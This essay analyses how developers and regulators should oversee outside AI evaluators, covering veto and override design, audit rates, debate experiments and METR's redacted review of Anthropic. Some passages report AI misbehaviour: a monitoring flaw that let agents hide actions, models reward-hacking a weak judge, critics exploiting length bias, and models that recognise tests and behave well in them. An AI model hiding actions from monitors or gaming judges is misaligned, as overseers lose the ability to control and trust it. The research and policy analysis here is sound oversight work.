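Overruling an expert is different from checking its work. Aghion and Tirole point out that closer monitoring makes people behave better when everybody knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement. The Gujarat auditors reported pollution more honestly once engineering colleges repeated some of their measurements. So checking whether an evaluator ran its tests need not discourage it, but an evaluator whose conclusions the overseer routinely rejects will probably search less hard for unfamiliar problems. Rejection may discourage a nonprofit less if it can publish its findings, since they can influence people other than the overseer.

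Ball and Gao study an expert that makes the decision but has to put in effort to learn the right answer. They find that if the expert's bias is small, the overseer should forbid the options closest to the one it would choose without investigating. For example, an evaluator that could always impose moderate restrictions might do so without investigating much. If it had to choose between light and heavy restrictions, guessing would be riskier, so it would have more reason to investigate. But this rule also prevents the evaluator from imposing moderate restrictions when they are the right answer.

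The expert in their model may even be more useful if it is slightly biased. Without information, an unbiased expert and the overseer would make the same choice, so forbidding that choice hurts both equally. If the expert is slightly biased, the overseer can make staying uninformed unpleasant for the expert while hurting itself less. This is a reason to prefer an evaluator that is somewhat more worried than the developer, as long as the evaluator must put effort into reaching its conclusions.

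### What evaluators of AI can decide

As of late 2026, outside evaluators' powers are mostly limited to advising developers and publishing some of their findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or provide more evidence for them. On this description, evaluators inform the developer's decision but do not make any part of it.

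OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four assessors follow the same approach. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. None of these is about whether a particular model is fit for release, so if Apollo rejected one, OpenAI would still have to decide what that meant for its next release.

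Evaluators have some control over how they work. METR will set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected for it to examine. Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests why a developer might allow this but keep the release decision. In their model, a principal that needs to attract an expert should hand over decisions that matter much more to the expert than to the principal. The order in which METR runs its searches matters a lot to METR and little to OpenAI, whereas a release could be worth billions to OpenAI.

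Whoever chooses what an evaluator examines has a large influence on what it can conclude. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, or let it dictate different terms to each of them. Even an evaluator with a veto over releases could be powerless if the developer controlled what it examined.

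Advice alone can achieve a lot if the developer can verify it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test a system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and told the evaluators it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators didn't need a veto because OpenAI's engineers could confirm each flaw themselves.

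Aghion and Tirole call this kind of information "hard", meaning that the recipient can verify it without effort or expense. Soft information can only be a suggestion. A judgement that a model would probably behave dangerously in untested situations is much softer than a working exploit, so a developer can dismiss it more easily. The pilot also shows a limit of advisory power, since METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes. An evaluator with authority over the release could have insisted on checking them before the release.

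Developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks, generally leave the decision with the developer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, shows what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI might lead a company to write. Under the August 2025 version, development or release goes ahead only if the risk is "deemed acceptable", and independent external assessment "may inform decisions". A November 2025 version would commit the developer to giving outside evaluators access to its most capable models, except those that qualify as similarly safe to earlier ones. METR says the draft doesn't represent its own recommendations, so it is better evidence of what the rules require than of what METR wants.

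The published dispute procedures mainly cover what an evaluator may report. Apollo Research, for instance, can use what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This lets Apollo object in public but doesn't let it appeal against a release.

The White House accord adds an expectation of outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed there to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Such an assessment can embarrass a company with weak controls, but it doesn't have to happen before a particular model is released.

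### Who can stop a release by law

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts that can send an alert to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. An alert can prompt the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The panel has neither power. This resembles the arrangement in which an expert advises, except that the overseer is a regulator with no revenue at stake in the release.

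California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An evaluator's report may therefore become public or influence a regulator, but the law doesn't make a release conditional on the evaluator's approval. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct.

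New York's legislature came closer to a ban with the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version forbade large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke this rule, and an evaluator's report could be useful evidence. The developer would still judge its own model first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that made it more like SB 53.

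Public authorities can also act after something has gone wrong. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control. A lawsuit may make a developer more careful with its next model, but it comes too late for an evaluator who wanted to prevent harm from the last one.

### The case for a veto

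The best argument for giving an evaluator a veto is that a developer doesn't bear all the harm it may cause. Suppose an unsafe release causes a loss of 100 units, of which only 20 fall on the developer and the rest on other people, while the developer bears the entire loss of 10 units from withholding a safe model. The developer will then withhold a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is above one in three. In the running example, an adverse verdict from the evaluator raises that chance to 30.8%, so the developer will release the model even if it believes the evaluator and reasons perfectly.

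With no other evidence, this developer will release every model, at a loss to everyone of 10 units per model. If the evaluator could block releases, the loss would fall to 3.8. Better advice would do the same only if it were strong enough to change the developer's calculation of its own interest.

The result changes if the developer has good evidence of its own. Suppose it has the in-house test described earlier, which 90% of safe models and 15% of unsafe ones pass, whatever the evaluator's verdict. The table gives the average loss to everyone, including the developer, when the evaluator can only advise and when it can block.

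| Developer | Evaluator can only advise | Evaluator can block |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all the harm, no test of its own | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Counts a fifth of the harm, no test of its own | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Counts all the harm, has the in-house test | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Counts a fifth of the harm, has the in-house test | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Even a selfish developer does slightly better without the veto if it has the test. When a model draws an objection, the developer withholds it if it fails the test, because four fifths of such models are unsafe, and releases it if it passes, when only 6.9% are unsafe. A veto would block those releases and lose about 0.4 units per model on average, far less than the 6.2 units it saves when a selfish developer has no useful test.

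On these figures, a veto is better if nobody knows which kind of developer they are dealing with. The figures assume that the developer runs its test honestly, but leaders who badly want a release may persuade themselves that a weak test is a strong one. The developer may also bear much less than a fifth of the harm from a catastrophe, since a company can't lose more than it owns.

There are also good arguments against giving an evaluator a veto. An evaluator may not bear the consequences of its own mistakes either. If people blame it for accidents but never for the benefits lost when it blocks a safe model, it has reason to object too often. The developer at least loses revenue when it withholds a model, and its leaders answer to a board and sometimes to a court. An evaluator is also not an expert on how much danger the public should accept.

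A veto over every release would do more harm than good, because most models may be low-risk. If the initial chance of danger is only 2%, releasing every model leads to an average loss of 2 units, and giving the evaluator a veto raises that to 2.4. With the alarmist evaluator from the previous section, the average loss would be 6.1. A veto should therefore apply only to models that have reached a certain level of capability. METR's draft framework suggests how to define that level. Its example for cyberattacks is a model that succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

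Developers could respond to an evaluator's veto power by telling the evaluator less. Aghion and Tirole show that an expert whose aims differ enough from its superior's will withhold information that could help the superior overrule it. In AI evaluation, the developer holds much of the information, and an evaluator with a veto could use that information to block the developer's product. If the developer also chooses the evaluator, a veto gives it a stronger reason to choose a lenient one. So a veto could make evaluation worse unless the evaluator is guaranteed access to information and appointed independently of the developer.

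A veto over release also does nothing about harm from a model that the developer uses internally. To address that harm, the evaluator would need authority over training runs or internal access, where decisions are much more frequent. An evaluator that had to approve each decision could become overloaded and start approving them without review, leaving the real authority with the developer.

### Making an override expensive

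Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise they call contingent delegation. The expert's choice stands unless the overseer accepts a substantial burden to reverse it, so the overseer intervenes only when a lot is at stake. They give the example of a president, whom a legislature can remove only through impeachment. An AI developer that overrides an objection might have to give public notice that it did so, accept a delay, or lose some legal protection.

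In the running example, a small cost for overriding is enough. After an adverse verdict, the selfish developer without a test expects to lose 6.2 units of its own by releasing the model and 6.9 by withholding it. It will follow the verdict if an override costs it more than 0.8 units. A developer that counts all the harm and has evidence from its in-house test expects to gain 2.4 units by overriding, so it will still override if the cost is lower than that. Any cost between 0.8 and 2.4 therefore stops a developer from overriding without good evidence while still allowing an override backed by it. Even if an override cost of 1 were pure waste, it would add less than 0.2 units per model to the average loss, so this arrangement would do better than a veto whenever the developer has the test.

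In practice nobody knows these amounts, and a penalty that deters a start-up may not deter a company with tens of billions in revenue. Publicity is probably the most important penalty that evaluators can impose at the moment, because a developer that can keep an objection secret can override it without consequence. This makes the evaluators' right to publish more valuable than its modest place in their contracts suggests.

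SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models and that developers of certified models have a defence if someone sued them over harm the models caused. A developer could still release an uncertified model, but without that defence. The penalty for skipping certification would therefore rise with the expected harm, which is an advantage over a fixed fine. But a developer with a certificate would have less to fear from a lawsuit, so a careless certifier could do more damage than a careless adviser.

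The overseer also has to decide who may authorise an override. If the executives responsible for a product's revenue can do it, overriding needs to be difficult. Aghion and Tirole suggest delegating some decisions to an intermediary whose aims lie between those of the two parties, and Dessein also found cases where this is best. A board safety committee could be this intermediary if its members' pay didn't depend on the release. The executives would give their reasons in writing, the evaluator would reply, and the committee would decide by a fixed date. The company would keep the last word and the responsibility, but the people who most wanted the release would no longer decide alone.

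Dessein found that an overseer who delegates a decision but keeps a veto over the expert's choice typically does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who expects rejections will tailor its proposals to what the overseer will accept, which makes them less informative. Likewise, a committee that overturned every objection it mildly disagreed with would soon receive objections written to please it. It would do better to announce in advance that it will overturn an objection only on specified grounds, such as evidence the evaluator had not seen.

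For models capable of severe harm, it seems better to have a public authority that the evaluator can alert and that can stop a release, as in the EU, than to let the developer override the evaluator freely or give a private evaluator an absolute veto. If the developer bears too little of the harm for any realistic penalty to deter it, someone outside the company needs the power to stop the release. A public authority should hold that power because it can weigh the harm to people who have no say in the developer's decisions and can answer to them for the result.

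## Deciding how much checking to pay for

Whoever makes the final decision on a release can usually buy more information first. The leaders in the running example might ask their own staff to check a few of the evaluator's findings, or pay another organisation to repeat all of its tests. A check is worth paying for only if it might change their decision, so its value depends on what they would do without it.

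### The most a check can be worth

After an adverse verdict, the leaders estimate a 30.8% chance that the model is unsafe and withhold it. Withholding a safe model loses them 10 units, so their expected loss is 6.9 units. A check that settled the question for certain would remove that loss, so they should pay at most 6.9 units for it. After a clearance, they release the model, which has a 2.7% chance of causing a loss of 100 units, so the same check is worth at most 2.7 units.

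Delay reduces both figures. If the check takes a month, and that delay loses 1 of the 10 units that a safe model would bring, the check is worth 6.2 units after an objection and 1.7 after a clearance. The proportional drop is larger after a clearance because the leaders would otherwise release the model immediately.

A conclusive check is worth the most, 9.1 units, when the chance of danger equals the leaders' threshold of 9.1%, because they then have no reason to prefer either option. Suspicion of the evaluator matters so much because it moves the chance of danger closer to that threshold. If the evaluator is captured and catches only 40% of unsafe models, a conclusive check is worth 8.2 units after an objection and 7.7 after a clearance. Suspecting capture raises the value of checking an objection by less than a fifth but nearly triples the value of checking a clearance.

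Real checks are rarely conclusive. The table compares a conclusive check with a second evaluator that has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently.

| First evaluator | Conclusive check after an objection | Conclusive check after a clearance | Second evaluator after an objection | Second evaluator after a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
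| Captured | 8.2 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Alarmist | 8.6 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

If the original evaluator objects, a second opinion from an equally good one is worth zero because it can't change the leaders' decision. Even if the second evaluator clears the model, the two verdicts cancel out and the chance of danger returns to 10%, which is still above the threshold for withholding the model. An evaluator with half the error rates would be worth 3.2 units. Second opinions are most useful to leaders who have a specific reason to distrust the first one.

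### Checking only some reports

Economists call a similar problem costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers wealth whose amount only the owner knows, unless someone pays to verify it. The standard example is a loan to a business whose results only the borrower knows. If the borrower's payment depended on an unchecked report, the borrower would always report whichever result required the smallest payment, so all unchecked reports must lead to the same payment. The cheapest arrangement is for the borrower to pay a fixed sum, and for the lender to check the books only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. This is ordinary debt, with bankruptcy as the check, and Townsend offered the argument as one explanation of why simple debt contracts are so common.

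An overseer can apply the same rule by checking the reports that a dishonest evaluator would want to send. Just as a dishonest borrower claims to be unable to repay, an evaluator that wants to please the developer clears the model. In the calculation above, too, suspected capture was mainly a reason to check clearances. But the evaluator in the example clears 74% of models, so checking every clearance could be very expensive.

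Checking a random sample costs less than checking everything. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), Mookherjee and Png studied a government that must pay to observe a taxpayer's income. They showed that in very general circumstances the government should audit some reports at random and reward the audited taxpayers who reported truthfully.

It's easy to work out how often the overseer has to check. Suppose a false report gains the evaluator g if nobody catches it. If the overseer does catch it, the evaluator loses that gain and pays a penalty P. With a probability q of a check, lying is worth (1 − q)g − qP on average. The evaluator has no reason to lie if this is zero or less, which requires

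q ≥ g / (g + P)

If an evaluator gains 1 unit from an undetected lie and faces a penalty of 9 if caught, the overseer needs to check 10% of reports. At 5 units per check, that costs an average of 0.5 units per report. If the largest penalty the overseer can impose is 1, it has to check half of all reports. Rewarding honesty lowers the rate. With a penalty of 9 and a bonus of 10 for passing a check, an evaluator caught lying also loses the bonus, so checking 5% of reports is enough. The bonus costs an average of 0.5 units per report, but the overseer can recover some or all of that by paying a lower basic fee.

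The engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements. By this formula, that rate deters a false reading only if an auditor who is caught loses at least four times what the false reading would have gained them. An AI evaluator that expects years of work from a grateful developer may have far more to gain than any overseer can take away, and then no affordable rate of checking will deter it.

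Overseers may also find it hard to keep their promise to check. If the threat of checking works, the reports are honest, and the overseer gains little from paying to confirm them. An evaluator that foresees this will stop taking the threat seriously. The overseer can avoid the problem by setting the money aside in advance and letting somebody else draw the sample of reports to check.

Random checks deter only deliberate misconduct, such as lying or skipping the work. They may reveal an honest mistake in the reports the overseer picks, but an evaluator that believes its tests are sound won't change them just because they might be checked.

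### Choosing whom to check when nobody can pay

Sometimes the overseer can't use rewards or fines. Suppose a developer has one secure room for outside testing this month, and three evaluators each claim that their concern is the most urgent. The developer can verify how urgent a concern is, but only at a cost. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, found the best rule for such problems. The developer names a favourite and a threshold in advance. If every other evaluator's claim falls below the threshold, the favourite gets the room and the developer checks nobody. Otherwise the developer checks whoever made the highest claim, and that evaluator gets the room only if the claim is confirmed.

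No evaluator gains by exaggerating under this rule, because the developer checks any claim that could displace the favourite. Suppose each concern's urgency is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a check costs c, and the highest claim from the favourite's rivals is x. Giving the favourite the room without a check is worth 0.5 on average. Checking that claim is worth (1 + x²)/2 − c on average, since the room then goes to whichever concern is more urgent. The check is therefore worthwhile only if x is above √(2c), a threshold of 0.2 if a check costs 0.02 and 0.4 if it costs 0.08.

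This rule works because anyone who makes a false claim loses the room. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017), the check comes after the prize is awarded, and a liar loses only part of its value. With many claimants, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks a winner from the shortlist at random. Giving modest claimants a chance of winning leaves them less to gain by lying.

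A regulator responsible for ten developers may have the staff to examine only two. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies an overseer in this position, who decides how much of something to allow each party when they all want as much as possible. The best policy combines targeted random audits with allowances that differ from the overseer's ideal, because audits alone can't keep every party honest.

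### When the check itself can be wrong

All these models assume that a check reveals the truth. That is reasonable for a bank balance, but even a tax audit doesn't always do so. In a co-written paper on American tax enforcement, Slemrod (1988) treats the income an auditor would assess as partly random, because the tax code is vague and auditors' judgements vary. Someone who checks an AI evaluation is in a much worse position, since nobody may ever learn whether the model was dangerous.

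Errors in the check raise the audit rate the overseer needs. Suppose a check exposes a false report with probability s and wrongly condemns an honest one with probability e. Honest evaluators now pay some penalties too, so honesty is the better choice only if

q ≥ g / (s(g + P) − eP)

With the same gain of 1 and penalty of 9, if a check exposes 80% of false reports but wrongly penalizes 20% of honest ones, the overseer must check 16% of reports, up from 10%. An honest evaluator would lose about 0.3 units per report to undeserved penalties, and might reasonably ask for a higher fee. If the check exposes 35% of false reports and wrongly penalizes 30% of honest ones, even checking every report would not make honesty more profitable than lying.

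*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* requires estimating how often each round of checking passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates were 30% and 10%, a false claim would survive one round at most 40% of the time. Three independent rounds would let through at most 6.4% of false claims, but three rounds that miss the same errors might be no better than one.

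Repeated checks are easier to design for small claims than for a whole verdict, and much of the research on overseeing AI tries to break large questions into small ones. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current methods assume that a single person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. But experts may well disagree about some of them, such as how relevant one experiment is to whether a future AI agent is scheming. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are.

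### How debate works

Debate tries to make claims easier to judge by giving an opponent a reason to find their weakest points. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. A typical experiment works like this:

1. Researchers take a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each of two copies of a strong AI model.
2. Both copies write an opening argument at the same time, so neither can reply to the other yet.
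3. In each later round, both read everything written so far, then defend their own answer and attack the other one.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, often three, a weaker AI model or a human judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.
5. The researchers compare the judge's choice with the correct answer, which they knew all along.

Proponents of debate hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would give the debater with the true answer an advantage. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears only one side.

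### The experiments up to 2024

Early experiments gave the judge less information than the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the text. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

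Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. An overseer that hears from only one expert could therefore do worse as that expert gets better at arguing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) connects consultancy with automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

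Khan's judges mainly lacked access to the story, which verified quotations partly provided. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps judges who lack skill. They used AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with 128 questions from each. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. The comparison with consultancy also favours debate, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged, because their consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

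In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and the judge was just as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. The judge was much better at noticing when a debater chose wrongly. Choosing an answer is closer to an honest evaluator's position than being assigned a lie, so this result gives a board a better reason to want someone to argue the other side.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

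Boards usually have opinions before they read a report, and so did the judges in the next experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Among sceptics, debate had no statistically significant advantage over consultancy.

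When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% were still right at the end. Judges were overconfident after both consultancy and debate, though less so after debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used more capable debaters and unfamiliar science. Its human experiments had 507 participants, who judged claims about topics such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). About half the participants in each experiment started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after consultancy. The debate group happened to start about ten points lower, so the final scores differ by much less than the changes do. Even after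 debate, accuracy was poor for questions with two answers, where guessing would score about 50%.

Carro and colleagues also combined the judgements of several people. When participants voted after a debate, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate among themselves did not measurably improve accuracy. A board could copy this cheaply by having its members record their views and confidence separately before they meet.

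AI judges gave much less consistent results. With no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, but that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. When Carro and colleagues forced panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, accuracy fell, mostly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the right answer. An overseer that delegates its judging to a cheap AI model could therefore get less accurate judgments with a debate than without one.

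*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic decided for itself whether to agree, and the judge saw the whole problem. Debate improved the judge's score for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with hearing only the proposer, in three of five pairings of models. It had no effect in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points for itself. In the two pairings where it had no effect, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge did less checking of its own once the critic had spoken, tending to summarise the critic's objection as testimony.

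Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they found that nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a second proposer-style advocate didn't help in the programming tests. An overseer could therefore save money by commissioning a single written critique of the verdict, from a body that is better than its own staff at finding such errors, and then having those staff test the objections.

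An evaluator that reports to the same board for years may learn which arguments the board accepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this danger in AI training. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer, and the model soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. When they added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded only answers they knew to be correct.

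The critic could fool the judge too. In preliminary runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but left less room for objections that needed a longer explanation. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. A developer's staff could likewise overwhelm a board with objections to an adverse verdict, so a page limit on both sides seems wise.

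### Paying experts by comparing them

Debate still needs a judge who can recognise a good argument. Peer prediction avoids this by paying experts according to how well their reports predict each other's, without anyone learning the truth. Suppose two evaluators with the original error rates examine the same model separately. The overseer turns each evaluator's report into a forecast of the other's. The forecast is a 38% chance of an objection if the evaluator objects, and 22% if it clears the model. The overseer pays more for forecasts with a smaller squared error, so if one evaluator is honest, the other gets the best expected score by being honest too. Paying them simply for agreeing would not work, because an evaluator that found a problem would still expect only a 38% chance that the other did, and would earn more by clearing the model.

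The scheme fails if the two evaluators collude. Honest evaluators would have an average squared error of 0.19, but two that agreed to clear everything would cut it to 0.05 and earn more for doing no work. The scheme also can't distinguish agreement on the truth from a shared mistake. If a model recognises the tests that both evaluators use and behaves well in them, both will clear it and be paid well. Peer prediction therefore works best for many small judgements by experts who don't know each other, and the few organisations that evaluate the most advanced AI models hardly fit that description.

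### What to buy first

Spot checks should usually come first because they are cheap and help the overseer decide whether to pay for more checking. If a tenth of the claims in a report are wrong, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Measuring the error rate takes more work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the number of human checks as θ(1 − θ)/τ², where θ is the share being estimated and τ is the acceptable standard error. If about 80% of claims are correct and the overseer wants a standard error of five percentage points, it needs 64 checks.

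An AI model can do some of this checking, but people then have to check a sample of its decisions to measure its errors. According to the same paper, this lowers the cost only if correcting for those errors adds less uncertainty per human check than direct checking would. Otherwise the overseer should pay people to check the claims directly, even if the AI model is free.

Suppose the evaluator has cleared the model, but before the clearance the leaders thought there was a one in five chance that the evaluator's tests were broken and would clear any model. The chance that the model is unsafe is now 4.5%, so they will release it. A spot check that reveals whether the tests worked is worth only about 0.25 units by itself. If the leaders can also buy a conclusive replication for 5 units, the spot check is worth about 1.3 units, because they can use its result to decide whether the replication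 is worth buying.

The next check worth paying for is a second evaluator, if it is likely to notice what the first one missed. If the second evaluator wrongly objects to 20% of safe models, it has to catch at least 72% of the unsafe models that the first one cleared. Otherwise its objection won't raise the chance of danger to the leaders' threshold, and they will release the model anyway. A second evaluator that uses the same tests as the first is unlikely to catch that many.

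Evaluators that seem separate can make many of the same errors, as studies of AI judges show. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three small AI models that graded answers as correct or incorrect. The best panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which a specialised grading model was confidently wrong. The middle verdict of three stronger AI judges matched the wrong answer in 82 of them. Some of the official answers may have been mistaken, but an overseer relying on the panel would have had no warning either way.

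Full replication comes last because it costs the most, though the leaders may sometimes want to go straight to it. A conclusive replication priced at 5 units is worth buying after the original evaluator objects, because it saves 6.9 units, but not after a clearance, because it then saves only 2.7. If the leaders suspect capture, it is worth buying after a clearance too. If the replication instead gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, independently of the first evaluator, its value after an objection falls from 6.9 to 5.0 units, and the leaders only break even.

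A developer may decline to buy a replication that would benefit everyone. If the developer bears only a fifth of the harm from an unsafe release, as in the earlier case for a veto, a conclusive check on a captured evaluator's clearance is worth 1.5 units to the developer and 7.7 to everyone together. The check costs 5 units, so the developer won't buy it. A regulator or a pooled fund should therefore pay for checks on clearances.

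## Reading a verdict whose evidence is withheld

Outsiders can't spot-check a report if the developer has removed the evidence. On 5 November 2026, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers had to decide how much to trust an evaluator whose reasons they could only partly see.

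### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. To find out whether this speedup was happening, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models.

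Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index, AECI, that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models had climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

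The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

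METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave this little weight because the answers took little effort and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

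METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power. It found no convincing evidence of any. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

### The redactions and Anthropic's defence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms for the public version. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the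 same day.

According to Bot Mutiny, the material that METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal."

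Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off, said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

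McCandlish's argument is strongest for material that a competitor could use, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. It gives a good reason not to publish such material, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a few readers bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Legislators could then check METR's reasoning without revealing it to competitors, as long as they had expert help and kept the report secret.

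### Why silence looks like bad news

Economists have an argument for distrusting anyone who withholds evidence. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, consider a seller who knows how good a product is. The seller can stay silent but can't lie, perhaps because buyers can verify what the seller discloses or because the law punishes fraud.

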